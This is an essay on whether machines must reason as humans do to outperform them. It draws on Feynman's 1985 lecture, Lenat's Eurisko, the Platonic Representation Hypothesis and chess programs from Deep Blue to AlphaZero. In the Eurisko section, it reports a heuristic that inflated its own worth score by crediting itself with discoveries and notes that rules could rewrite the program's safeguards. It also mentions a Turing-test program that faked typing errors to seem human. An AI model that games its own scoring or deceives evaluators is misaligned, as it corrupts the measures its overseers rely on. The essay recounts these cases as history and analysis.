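# Must machines reason as humans do to outperform them?

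## What is the question, and what did Feynman say about it?

Whether a machine must reason as people do to outperform them is a question for both engineering and the philosophy of mind. Much of the evidence comes from chess, because a game has a clear winner, programs have long played better than any person, and researchers can look inside those programs and compare what they find with what human players know. The question also arises for language models, the systems that write the text of today's chatbots. It matters in practice because people who act on a machine's answer want to predict or check it, and unfamiliar reasoning makes both harder.

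The physicist Richard Feynman (1918–1988) gave a well-known answer on 26 September 1985, in a lecture on computers during the *Idiosyncratic Thinking Workshop* at the Esalen Institute in Big Sur, California. Someone in the audience asked whether there would ever be a machine that thinks like human beings and is more intelligent than they are. Feynman treated this as two questions. He said that machines would not think like people, and that whether they would be more intelligent depends on what intelligence is, which the questioner would have to define first. *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Veisdal's *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) both transcribe the answer. The transcripts differ in some wording but agree on the argument and the examples.

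### Wheels, wings and sums

Feynman answered "no" because engineers try to make a machine work as efficiently as they can with the materials they have, and those materials are not nerves. Someone who wants to move fast over the ground could build a machine that runs like a cheetah, but it is easier to use wheels. Airplanes fly with propellers or jet engines instead of flapping their wings. He concluded that later machines would not think as people think "in that sense".

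Feynman had used the same animals seven weeks earlier in a Tokyo lecture, printed as *The Computing Machines in the Future* (2008). He said that an engineer need not understand feathers to make a flying machine, or the levers in a cheetah's leg to make a car. He also warned that an engineer may guess how the brain works, use that guess to build a machine that works very well, and still have learned nothing about the brain.

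The Tokyo claim is weaker than the Californian one. In Tokyo Feynman said that imitation is not *necessary*, and a single successful machine with an unfamiliar method is enough to prove him right. In California he said that imitation *will not happen*, because different materials push builders towards different designs. That is a forecast about all later machines, and a machine that came to resemble people without anyone planning it would count against it. (Whether flight is a good model for thought in the first place is a separate dispute, which began before Feynman and went on after him.)

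Feynman's first mental example was arithmetic. He said computers do it faster than people and in a different way, but "it's fundamentally the same because in the end, the numbers are equivalent". Nobody would rebuild them to add as people do, he said, because human arithmetic is slow, cumbersome and full of errors. He then tested the audience's memory. He said he would read out some numbers and ask for every other one back in reverse order, but then asked for them all in the original order. He read fourteen digits, which were already too many to remember. He pointed out that a computer can take 50,000 numbers and return them in any order or add them up.

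Feynman then turned to what people did better than machines, such as recognizing Jane by her walk, or Jack from the back of his head at a distance. He considered the obvious program, which would store many pictures of Jack and compare each new view with them. It fails because the new view always differs in lighting, distance or the tilt of the head, and in 1985 nobody could write a definite procedure that allowed for all of that at a reasonable speed. Matching fingerprints was a similar problem, because dirt, pressure and the angle of the finger change the print, though he thought machines were close to managing it.

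This last example is out of date. Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?* notes that machine learning has since reversed the human advantage in face recognition. Feynman's argument still holds, because he presented recognition as something machines could not do well at the time, not as a permanent limit. But he did not foresee in this answer how the gap would close. He spoke as though a person would have to work out the procedure before giving it to the machine.

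### The program that won with strange fleets

A second questioner asked whether computers can discover new ideas by themselves. Feynman first complained that people look at what a machine does and then also demand that it feel good while doing it, or that it understand. He compared this to asking whether the machine will be able to scratch the lice out of its hair, when it has neither hair nor lice. He wanted to compare results. His example was weather forecasting, where machines might overtake people by doing more of what people already do, comparing today's weather with more old records and including more variables in the calculation. But he said people would have supplied the procedure in that case.

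As an example of a machine that was not given a procedure, Feynman described the work of "a man by the name of Lenat", Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University. Lenat's program Eurisko searched for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, and recorded how well each one worked. Feynman said it had won a fleet-design game two years running with navies that no sensible player would have built. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) confirms the outline of this story but corrects many of the details.

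The game was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each entrant spends an imaginary trillion credits on a futuristic fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and guns. A ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet may have up to 100 ships, so there are too many possible designs to try them all. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a reasonable starting fleet. Eurisko then altered the fleet and simulated a battle between the old version and the new one. It compared the winner with the loser, proposed several general rules that would each have favoured the winner, and tested them against the records of earlier battles. The rules that survived narrowed the next round of alterations. Every concept also had a score for its worth, up to 1,000. The score for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as the simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour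 to withstand them.

Feynman said that a single enormous battleship won the first year and 100,000 tiny boats won the second. According to Lenat, Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships, each built around one huge gun. In a typical battle, Eurisko had 81 ships left against 15 after the first exchange of fire, 70 against 11 after the second, and 46 against 1 after the fourth. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Feynman said that Lenat was not allowed to play in the third year. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

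Eurisko's success is only partly a case of a machine outperforming people by thinking differently. Lenat went through its output every morning, threw out rules he judged bad and rewarded those he liked, and he claimed 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win. The concepts were human ones that he had entered by hand, and a heuristic such as "try extreme cases", which Feynman mentioned, is advice that any teacher might give. The fleets were strange, though, and many of their advantages came from loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

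Lenat attributed Eurisko's success partly to its lack of common sense. Most designers relied on theirs and carried over rules that hold for real fleets. But being a computer program was not enough. The game's own designers had run a conventional optimisation on a computer, and the result was about 20 giant ships, much the same fleet that the human entrants chose.

Feynman finished with the program's faults. He said Lenat found one morning that heuristic 693 had scored 999 out of 1,000, and that its rule was to always give credit to heuristic 693. In Lenat's paper, the rule is H59, which reached a worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. This was hard to prevent because the rules could change the program's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code from being changed by any rule. Another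 rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That problem ended when Eurisko deleted the rule itself, among the first to go.

Feynman saw both faults as signs of intelligence, since people also find crazy ways of avoiding work. He said that intelligent machines were getting close and were showing the "necessary weaknesses". (The 2025 transcript continues "of intelligent machines", while Open Culture has "of intelligence", which would include people.) Although he had denied that machines would think like people, he ended the lecture with a machine failing in a way he recognized from people.

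### Four ways to compare two reasoners

There is no contradiction here if we separate four ways in which two reasoners can be alike or different: their *results*, their *method* (the steps they take), their *concepts* (what they represent while taking those steps) and their *hardware*. A pocket calculator, for example, can match a person in some of these ways and differ in others.

A careful person and a calculator both get 3,196 for 47 × 68. A person who learned long multiplication works out 47 × 8 = 376 and 47 × 60 = 2,820, then adds the two. A simple calculator can add 47 eight times and 470 six times, which gives the same 376 and 2,820 without a times table. The methods differ, but less than talk of "alien" arithmetic suggests. They share the concept of place value, but the person also knows that the answer must be somewhat below 50 × 70 = 3,500, and would distrust a display of 31,960.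 The calculator has no representation of "about the right size". The calculator's transistors and the person's nerve cells have almost nothing in common.

"Machines need not think like us" is therefore at least three claims, about hardware, method and concepts. The claim about hardware is obviously true, as the calculator shows. The claim about method is true for arithmetic and needs checking task by task. The claim about concepts is the most open, because two players could examine very different numbers of chess positions and still both notice that a king is in danger. Feynman argues that because the materials differ, the machine will work differently. This moves from hardware to method and does not address concepts. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, since different materials can carry out the same steps, as the calculator nearly does.

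Here, a machine *outperforms* people if it gets better results than they do on a stated task under a stated measure, however it gets them. Both the task and the measure need stating, because "better than people" can mean better than the average player or better than the world champion. Feynman noted that the chess machines of 1985 already beat most people, and that this impressed nobody because everyone immediately asked how they would do against the masters. The measure can also include time. Feynman remarked that a forecast for three days ahead is useless unless it is ready within three days.

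### How a chess program chooses a move

Feynman also said in Tokyo that chess machines try millions of alternatives, while a master recognises patterns and looks at only thirty or forty positions before deciding. He thought this difference explained why programs were still poor at Go, a board game with simpler rules than chess but far more possible moves in each position. He told the audience that recognising patterns might matter more for the future of computers than anything else in his lecture. This is in slight tension with his point about birds, because he seems to have thought that to play Go well, machines would need something people already had, even if they acquired it in another way.

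Trying alternatives is called *search*. The program examines possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side already lead to about 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or 1.5 million, sequences. The program cannot search to the end of the game, so it stops earlier and scores the positions it has reached with an *evaluation function*, which gives a position a number without looking any further ahead. By convention, a positive number means White is better, and a value of 1 is worth roughly one pawn.

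Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function gives +3 and −1 to the positions after A, and +1 and +0.5 to those after B. Move A could lead to the best of the four positions, but Black will choose the reply worth −1. After B, Black's best reply still leaves White with +0.5, so the program plays B. The program can repeat this reasoning backwards from the furthest positions to the present one, at any depth.

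Search and evaluation can make up for each other to some extent. A program with a crude evaluation function may still play well if it looks far enough ahead to see captures coming, and one with a subtle function can play well while examining fewer positions. People write the rules for a *handcrafted* evaluation, such as adding points for a rook and subtracting them for an exposed king. In a *learned* evaluation, the numbers come from training a neural network.

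### Networks, self-play and ratings

A neural network is a long calculation built from many small, similar steps. Each step is carried out by a unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. For example, with inputs of 1, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5, −2 and −0.2, the sum is 0.3, so the unit outputs 0.3. A *layer* is a group of units that work in parallel on the previous layer's output. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*, and researchers who want to know what a network represents mostly study these.

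For chess, the first layer receives facts about the position, called *input features*. A simple scheme uses 768 numbers, one for each combination of the six kinds of piece, two colours and 64 squares. Each number is 1 if that piece is on that square and 0 if not. The last layer may produce a single number, which serves as the evaluation. It may also produce a probability for each possible move, and the network, or the part of it that does this, is then called a *policy network*.

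*Training* sets the weights. They start out more or less random, so the first outputs are useless. Suppose the output should be 1 when White goes on to win and 0 when White loses, and the network gives 0.7 for a position from a game that White lost. The training procedure calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the output closer to 0, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over a great many positions. The middle layers can come to respond to patterns that nobody put into the input, called *learned features*. Because no programmer writes these features down, it takes research to find out whether they match human ideas.

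The positions can come from human games or from *self-play*, in which the program plays against itself, trains on the outcomes, and plays again with the improved network. Eurisko did something similar earlier when it simulated battles between its own fleets, though Lenat stepped in every morning. Self-play matters for Feynman's forecast because if a network has never received a human game and still ends up with a human concept, it cannot have copied that concept from human players.

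To say how much stronger one player is than another, chess uses the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the

expected score = 1/(1+10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect 0.5 a game. For a player rated 200 points higher, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. Over 100 games that comes to 76 points, which might be 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. At a difference of 400 points the expected score rises to 0.91.

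After each game, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. If the factor is 20, the stronger player in this example gains 20 × (1 − 0.76), or about 5 points, for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Ratings come only from results against other rated players, so a program's rating from games against other programs can't be compared directly with a human tournament rating, even when the numbers look similar.

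## Is the comparison with birds and airplanes a good argument?

Feynman moved quickly from airplanes to minds. His steps are easier to judge when we write them out:

1. More than one method can accomplish the same task.
2. Which method is cheapest depends on the materials.
3. Computers and brains consist of different materials.
4. Engineers look for the cheapest method and use it.
5. Therefore capable machines will not think as people do.

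People who repeat the comparison may mean the whole argument or only part of it. Premise 1 is that a different method can reach the same result. Premises 1 to 3 together suggest that, with different materials, a different method will usually take fewer resources. The conclusion is a forecast about all capable machines.

The airplane is enough to prove that a machine can outperform birds at flight without flying the way they do. Any other task needs its own example, such as the pocket calculator for arithmetic.

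The claim about cost is harder to establish because it includes the word "usually", and people picked the airplane and the wheel as examples because they fit. A camera doesn't fit, because although it is made of glass, metal and silicon, it focuses light through a lens onto a sensitive surface, much as an eye does. Cost also depends on how we describe the task. The computer scientists Hayes and Ford doubted in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that an airplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish from the ocean. Jet engines are a cheap way to carry two hundred people to another continent, but they don't help a machine perch. The human method might well be the cheapest for a task that people define by their own abilities, such as comforting a friend, and the airplane example isn't evidence either way.

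The forecast also assumes that engineers know which methods exist and can choose between them. And it extends a conclusion about methods to thought in general. A wing has no representation of the air around it, so facts about wings cannot show whether machines will share our concepts.

### The comparison before and after Feynman

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the best-known test for machine thought and also considered that a machine might think in its own way. The test is a game in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for a person. Turing raised the objection that machines might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and that such a machine could fail the game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game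 well.

Turing mentioned an airplane on the same page, but for another purpose. He wrote that we should not penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an airplane. To pass for a person, a machine must hide how well it can add. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

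A later passage in Turing's paper bears more directly on Feynman's argument. Turing thought it a superficial similarity that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, though people often considered it important. Charles Babbage had planned a digital computer in the nineteenth century that would have run entirely on wheels and cards. Turing advised readers to look for "mathematical analogies of function" instead. By the same reasoning, a difference in materials alone is poor evidence that computers and brains use different methods. Turing also explained that a digital computer with enough storage can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, "considerations of speed apart". So if someone can write the human method down, a computer can follow it. The computer's materials can only make it slow, so Feynman's forecast depends on speed.

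Flight became a common comparison in the 1960s. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used it in *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*. A bibliography reproduced by the bookseller Ptak (2011) dates the RAND version to 30 September 1960 and the magazine version to March 1963. The article that Ptak quotes alongside it uses a bicycle instead, arguing that a cyclist would be world champion if the Olympics allowed bicycles in footraces. Its author thought that a ban on mechanical aids in chess would be a sign of progress, and chess now bans them. Campaigne, in a US government paper, called the development of flying a useful analogy and quoted Leonardo da Vinci's remark that a bird is an instrument "working according to Mathematical law". Leonardo drew flapping wings, but his remark attributes flight to mathematical law rather than to feathers.

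The closest forerunner of Feynman's version of the argument is *Computers Then and Now*, a 1967 lecture by the computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes. Wilkes said that animals and machines are made of entirely different materials and work on "quite different principles". He thought engineers who looked to animals for ideas had usually gone wrong, and gave the flying machine with flapping wings as an example. He was discussing factory assembly, where he expected robots to look more like machine tools than like fingers and thumbs.

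Dijkstra's famous remark about submarines often appears beside these comparisons, but he was making a different point. In *The threats to computing science*, a talk he gave ten months before Feynman's lecture, Dijkstra (1984) said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine moves through water whether or not we call that swimming. Dijkstra was dismissing the question of whether machines can think, so his remark supports neither the cost claim nor the forecast. He aimed it at Turing, a little unfairly, since Turing had also called the question too meaningless to discuss.

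Hayes and Ford developed the comparison most fully. They wanted AI researchers to stop treating Turing's game as their goal, and compared disguising a machine's inhuman talents to gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane. They thought that when nobody knew how birds flew, it made sense to copy as much as possible and find out which parts mattered. But they argued that progress came when inventors gave up imitation and set themselves separate, well-defined problems. The field's standard textbook has a shorter version, in which people succeeded at flight once they stopped imitating birds and learned aerodynamics. One edition credits the Wright brothers, while a later one credits engineers and inventors in general and adds wind tunnels.

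### What aviation took from birds

The textbook version leaves out how much early aviators learned from birds. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, published a book in 1889 on bird flight as the basis of aviation. He measured the lift of curved surfaces because birds' wings are curved. Hayes and Ford acknowledge that his gliders had wings and tails modelled on bird anatomy. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards and concluded that they recover from a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. He and his brother then built an airplane whose wings the pilot could twist with cables.

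Hayes and Ford are right that the Wrights did not set out to build a bird. The Wrights treated lift, power-to-weight ratio, and balance in each direction as separate problems, and used box kites, a launching catapult and vertical fins, none of which a bird has. But Hayes and Ford go too far when they write that nobody discovered the airfoil (the curved cross-section that gives a wing its lift) in nature. They argue that a real wing is too complicated and flexible to suggest the idea, and that people could recognize a gull's wing as an airfoil only after experimenting with artificial ones. That may be true of the theory of airfoils, but Lilienthal got the curve from birds.

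Nor did Wilkes have the principles right. Both kinds of wing hold up a weight by pushing air downwards, and one formula covers them both:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient.

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. A gull that weighs 10 newtons (about a kilogram) and has 0.2 square metres of wing carries 50 newtons per square metre. With an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and a lift coefficient of 0.8, it must fly at about 10 metres a second to stay up. An airliner's wing may carry 5,000 newtons per square metre, a hundred times as much. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so at the same coefficient the airliner needs only ten times the gull's speed, or about 100 metres a second, which is a little above the take-off speed of a large jet.

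Birds and airplanes do fly by different mechanisms. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, while an airplane gets its thrust from engines. But an engineer who understood only gulls would still know something true and useful about airliners. Hayes and Ford make the same point. They compare psychology to the study of natural flight and AI to aeronautical engineering, with computer science supplying the theory for both. They reject imitation but still expect minds and machines to share principles.

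The main rival to Feynman's forecast is the view that a demanding task has a structure of its own, so anything that learns to do it well must pick up the same concepts. The example of flight can't establish this view either. The laws of lift act on a wing whether or not anything represents them, but a concept is something a reasoner represents. The rival view therefore also needs the premise that doing the task well requires representing its structure.

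### Do hard tasks push learners towards the same concepts?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known modern statement of this view. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks recover the reality behind them.

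Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. First, fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows, which Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can rely on fur, wheels or size. If it must also recognize dogs, bicycles and toy cars, and handle photographs taken at night, most of these shortcuts fail. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Third, networks tend to learn simple solutions, which further limits the representations they are likely to end up with.

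They also prove convergence for a simplified world in which a network learns which events occur close together. Under their assumptions, the similarity it assigns to events *a* and *b* ends up equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(*a* given *b*) / P(*a*)].

Suppose smoke makes up 2 percent of all events but 40 percent of the events close to a fire. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3.0. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on captions will both arrive at 3.0 if every event has its own picture and its own caption, and neither loses any information. Real pictures and captions lose information. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues raise against their own argument.

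As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The numbers inside two networks have no common meaning, so they compared neighbours. For each caption, they listed the ten other captions that the language model placed closest to it. For the matching picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model placed closest, then counted how many of these belonged to captions on the first list. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. With 1,024 picture–caption pairs, lists chosen at random would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The agreement is therefore well above chance but far from complete,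 and Huh and colleagues leave open whether to call it strong.

Critics have since asked how much of the trend comes from the way it is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two sources of false agreement. On many measures, representations with more numbers per item look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures, recalculated the score each time, and counted only agreement above a level the shuffled scores rarely exceeded.

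This correction weakened the trend on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. On one of them, linear CKA, the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models match vision models better on which items are close to each other, but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues say this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

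Even the negative half of that result is now disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the wider trend, so it is still unclear whether the whole arrangement converges.

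Other critics doubt that the hypothesis is clear enough to test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations line up across different kinds of data, but objects that the original account defines "reality" as a probability distribution over events. Representations can't converge to a distribution, because a distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis risks mistaking chance correlations for real representation. That worry applies less to shared neighbours, which were still found after a correction for chance agreement.

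The remaining evidence does not yet support a claim about human thought. Two networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people, and these networks learned from photographs and sentences that people produced. Huh and colleagues cite research in which networks resemble brains. They argue, directly against Feynman, that networks running on silicon and brains made of nerve cells have to solve the same problem of finding the structure in images, text and sound. In one of their examples, models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does. But they add that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

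They also limit their argument to systems that must do many things well. For a single purpose, they write, there may be shortcuts, or even effective representations detached from reality. A chess program has a single purpose, so their hypothesis doesn't predict that it will share human concepts, although chess alone may be hard enough for the contravariance principle to apply. Systems that share a principle can still differ widely, as the gull and the airliner obey the same formula at speeds that differ by a factor of ten.

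### Designed machines and trained ones

Feynman pictured an engineer who considers legs and picks wheels. Nobody picks a modern neural network's method in that way, because engineers choose only its general layout, the data and the goal of training, and training then sets the weights. Turing allowed for something like this in 1950. He wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was "largely experimental". Premise 4 therefore needs rewording. Training tends to find methods that are easy for that kind of network to reach with those data, and an engineer may or may not have picked the same ones.

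Feynman said nobody would rebuild a computer to add as people do, and he argued from efficiency that machines would work differently from us. Training machines instead of designing their methods matters most for this argument when the data are human writing. Suppose a network must predict the next line of a pupil's long multiplication. Reproducing the pupil's steps, including the typical mistakes, may be the most efficient way to predict it. Training might then make the network calculate as people do without anyone deciding that it should, and the argument from efficiency would in this case predict resemblance.

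The comparison suggests only that a machine can match human output without sharing the process behind it. Hayes and Ford describe a program that won a competition based on Turing's game. It sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at the speed of a human typist. They note that a player succeeds by working out what would sound human, which is different from thinking as a human does. A language model's training includes no such deliberate trick, but it also rewards matching human text rather than reproducing the process behind it.

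In chess, researchers can train a network on self-play alone, without human data. If the network still acquires human concepts, the cause must be the game or the way such networks learn.

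## How did chess programs come to beat people, and what did learning replace?

Psychologists knew a good deal about how strong players choose moves long before programs could beat them. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and found no large differences in how far ahead they looked or how many moves they considered. Chase and Simon (1973), summarizing his results in *Perception in Chess*, wrote that masters perhaps consider even fewer moves, but they pick the right ones to examine. Weaker players spend much of their time on the consequences of bad moves.

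De Groot did find a large difference in memory. He showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. His masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 pieces out of 25. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, they correctly placed about 16, 8 and 4 pieces. But when the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master did no better than the others, so the master did not simply have a better memory.

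Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*. If a master can hold only about five items in short-term memory but places 20 pieces from memory, each item must be a group of four or five. To find the groups, Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view, and treated the pieces a player placed between two glances at it as one chunk. They then recorded whether one of two successive pieces attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on neighbouring squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type.

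Three players is a very small sample, and later work corrected one result. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, Gobet and Simon pooled many such experiments in 1996 and found that experts keep a slight advantage even on random boards. This fits the theory, since a few familiar groups will turn up by chance. It is less clear how chunks lead to moves. Critics point out that players can rarely choose a move from a small group of pieces alone, so search may matter more to masters than the memory tests suggest.

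### Two routes for a program

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, described two ways a chess program could search, one exhaustive and one selective. An exhaustive program follows every legal move to a fixed depth. Shannon estimated that one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, so three moves by each side give about a billion. A machine that evaluated a million positions a second, which he thought very optimistic, would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move. A selective program would drop most moves and follow the promising ones further, as de Groot's masters did.

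The selective approach appealed to people who wanted to copy human judgement. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described a program organised around goals such as keeping material even, controlling the centre and developing the pieces. The program generated moves separately for each goal. Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who was world chess champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, spent much of his later life on Pioneer, a program meant to plan as a master does. Neither program became a strong player.

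Chase and Simon's paper contains a likely reason. They thought that a master's perception of the board is too fast, and probably too far from conscious thought, for the master to describe it accurately. A programmer who asks a master for rules will therefore get only some of what the master uses. (Botvinnik could ask himself, and it did not help enough.)

Exhaustive search, meanwhile, came to need much less computation. In the earlier example, White chose between moves A and B. Suppose the program examines B first and finds that it guarantees +0.5. It then examines A and finds the reply worth −1. It can stop there, because A is already worse than B whatever the other reply leads to. Programmers call this *alpha-beta pruning*. It never changes the chosen move, and in the best case it reduces the 1.5 million sequences of four moves to about 2,450. The reduction depends on examining good moves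 first, so even an exhaustive program benefits from a rough idea of which moves are promising.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Deep Blue ran on 480 specially designed chess chips. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put its speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two a second.

Deep Blue's search was nothing like a person's, but many of the concepts in its evaluation function came from human players. The designers tried to put every evaluation term they found in chess books onto the chip, then added terms to cover known weaknesses of computers. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the team also changed the weights of positional features between games during the contest with Kasparov.

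Later programs followed the same plan for twenty years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the evaluation function of Stockfish, a free program that won the main computer championship in 2016. Its features included the values of pieces, the squares they stood on, how freely they could move, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. The program multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. For example, an extra pawn (+1.0), both bishops (+0.3) and an exposed king (−0.8) might come to +0.5. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

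A sum like this misleads in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken a protected pawn, White appears to be a pawn ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. Stockfish therefore played out captures before it applied the evaluation. Programs of this kind were already far stronger than people, but *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) points out that the evaluation could be only as good as the combined chess knowledge of the people who wrote it.

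### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, had no such rules. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, a neural network with random weights, and a method for searching through possible moves. They used the same algorithm for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

For each position, the network outputs a *policy*, which gives every legal move a probability, and a *value*, which is a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Both guide *Monte Carlo tree search*, which runs many short simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves through positions already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses the resulting value to update the average value of each move that led to it.

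At each step, the program picks the move with the highest score. In a simplified form of the rule,

score = average value + probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations from it:

| Move | Probability | Visits | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
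| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

In the next simulation, the program tries C because it has hardly examined that move, even though C looks worst. If C again turns out to be worth −0.30, its score falls to about 0.04 and the program goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

For training, AlphaZero plays against itself in this way and stores the positions. After each game, the training procedure changes the weights to reduce

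(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty for large weights.

Here *z* is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and *v* is the network's value for the position. For each move, *p* is the network's probability and *π* is the move's share of the search's visits. If the player lost and *v* was 0.4, the first term is 1.96, but if *v* was −0.9, it is only 0.01. The second term is large when the search often visits moves to which the network gave a low probability. If a move had a probability of 0.1 and received 60 percent of the visits, it contributes 1.38. With a probability of 0.6, it would contribute 0.31. The network thus learns to predict what a search would find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

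Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train AlphaZero's networks. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match at a minute a move, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 0.64 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Some critics thought the fixed time per move and the small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match under more usual conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

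AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's approach "arguably" more human-like, because the network concentrates the search on promising moves, as Shannon had proposed. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) supports this. From the spread of the policy network's probabilities, it estimates that about 2.6 trillion sequences are plausible for the first ten moves by each side, compared with about 1.6 × 10²⁸ if every legal move counted equally. This works out at roughly four candidate moves a turn out of 26. De Groot had drawn the same distinction between legal moves and those worth considering. AlphaZero searches narrowly, as a master does, but 80,000 positions a second is still 40,000 times Schaeffer's figure for a person.

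During self-play, AlphaZero also found and often played each of the twelve openings most common in human games. Tomašev and colleagues report that it strongly favours the Berlin Defence when White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, had used this defence successfully in his title match against Kasparov in 2000. He recalls that engines in the 1990s put White about a pawn ahead in the resulting endgame. He trusted his own judgement that Black was fine, and modern engines rate most of these positions as equal. In this case, AlphaZero's learned evaluation was closer to a human expert's judgement than the handcrafted evaluations of the 1990s engines were.

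### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from this history that building human knowledge into a program always helps at first but later holds it back. He concluded that general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually do better, and that the two most important are search and learning. Rich Sutton is a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, the kind of learning from results that AlphaZero uses.

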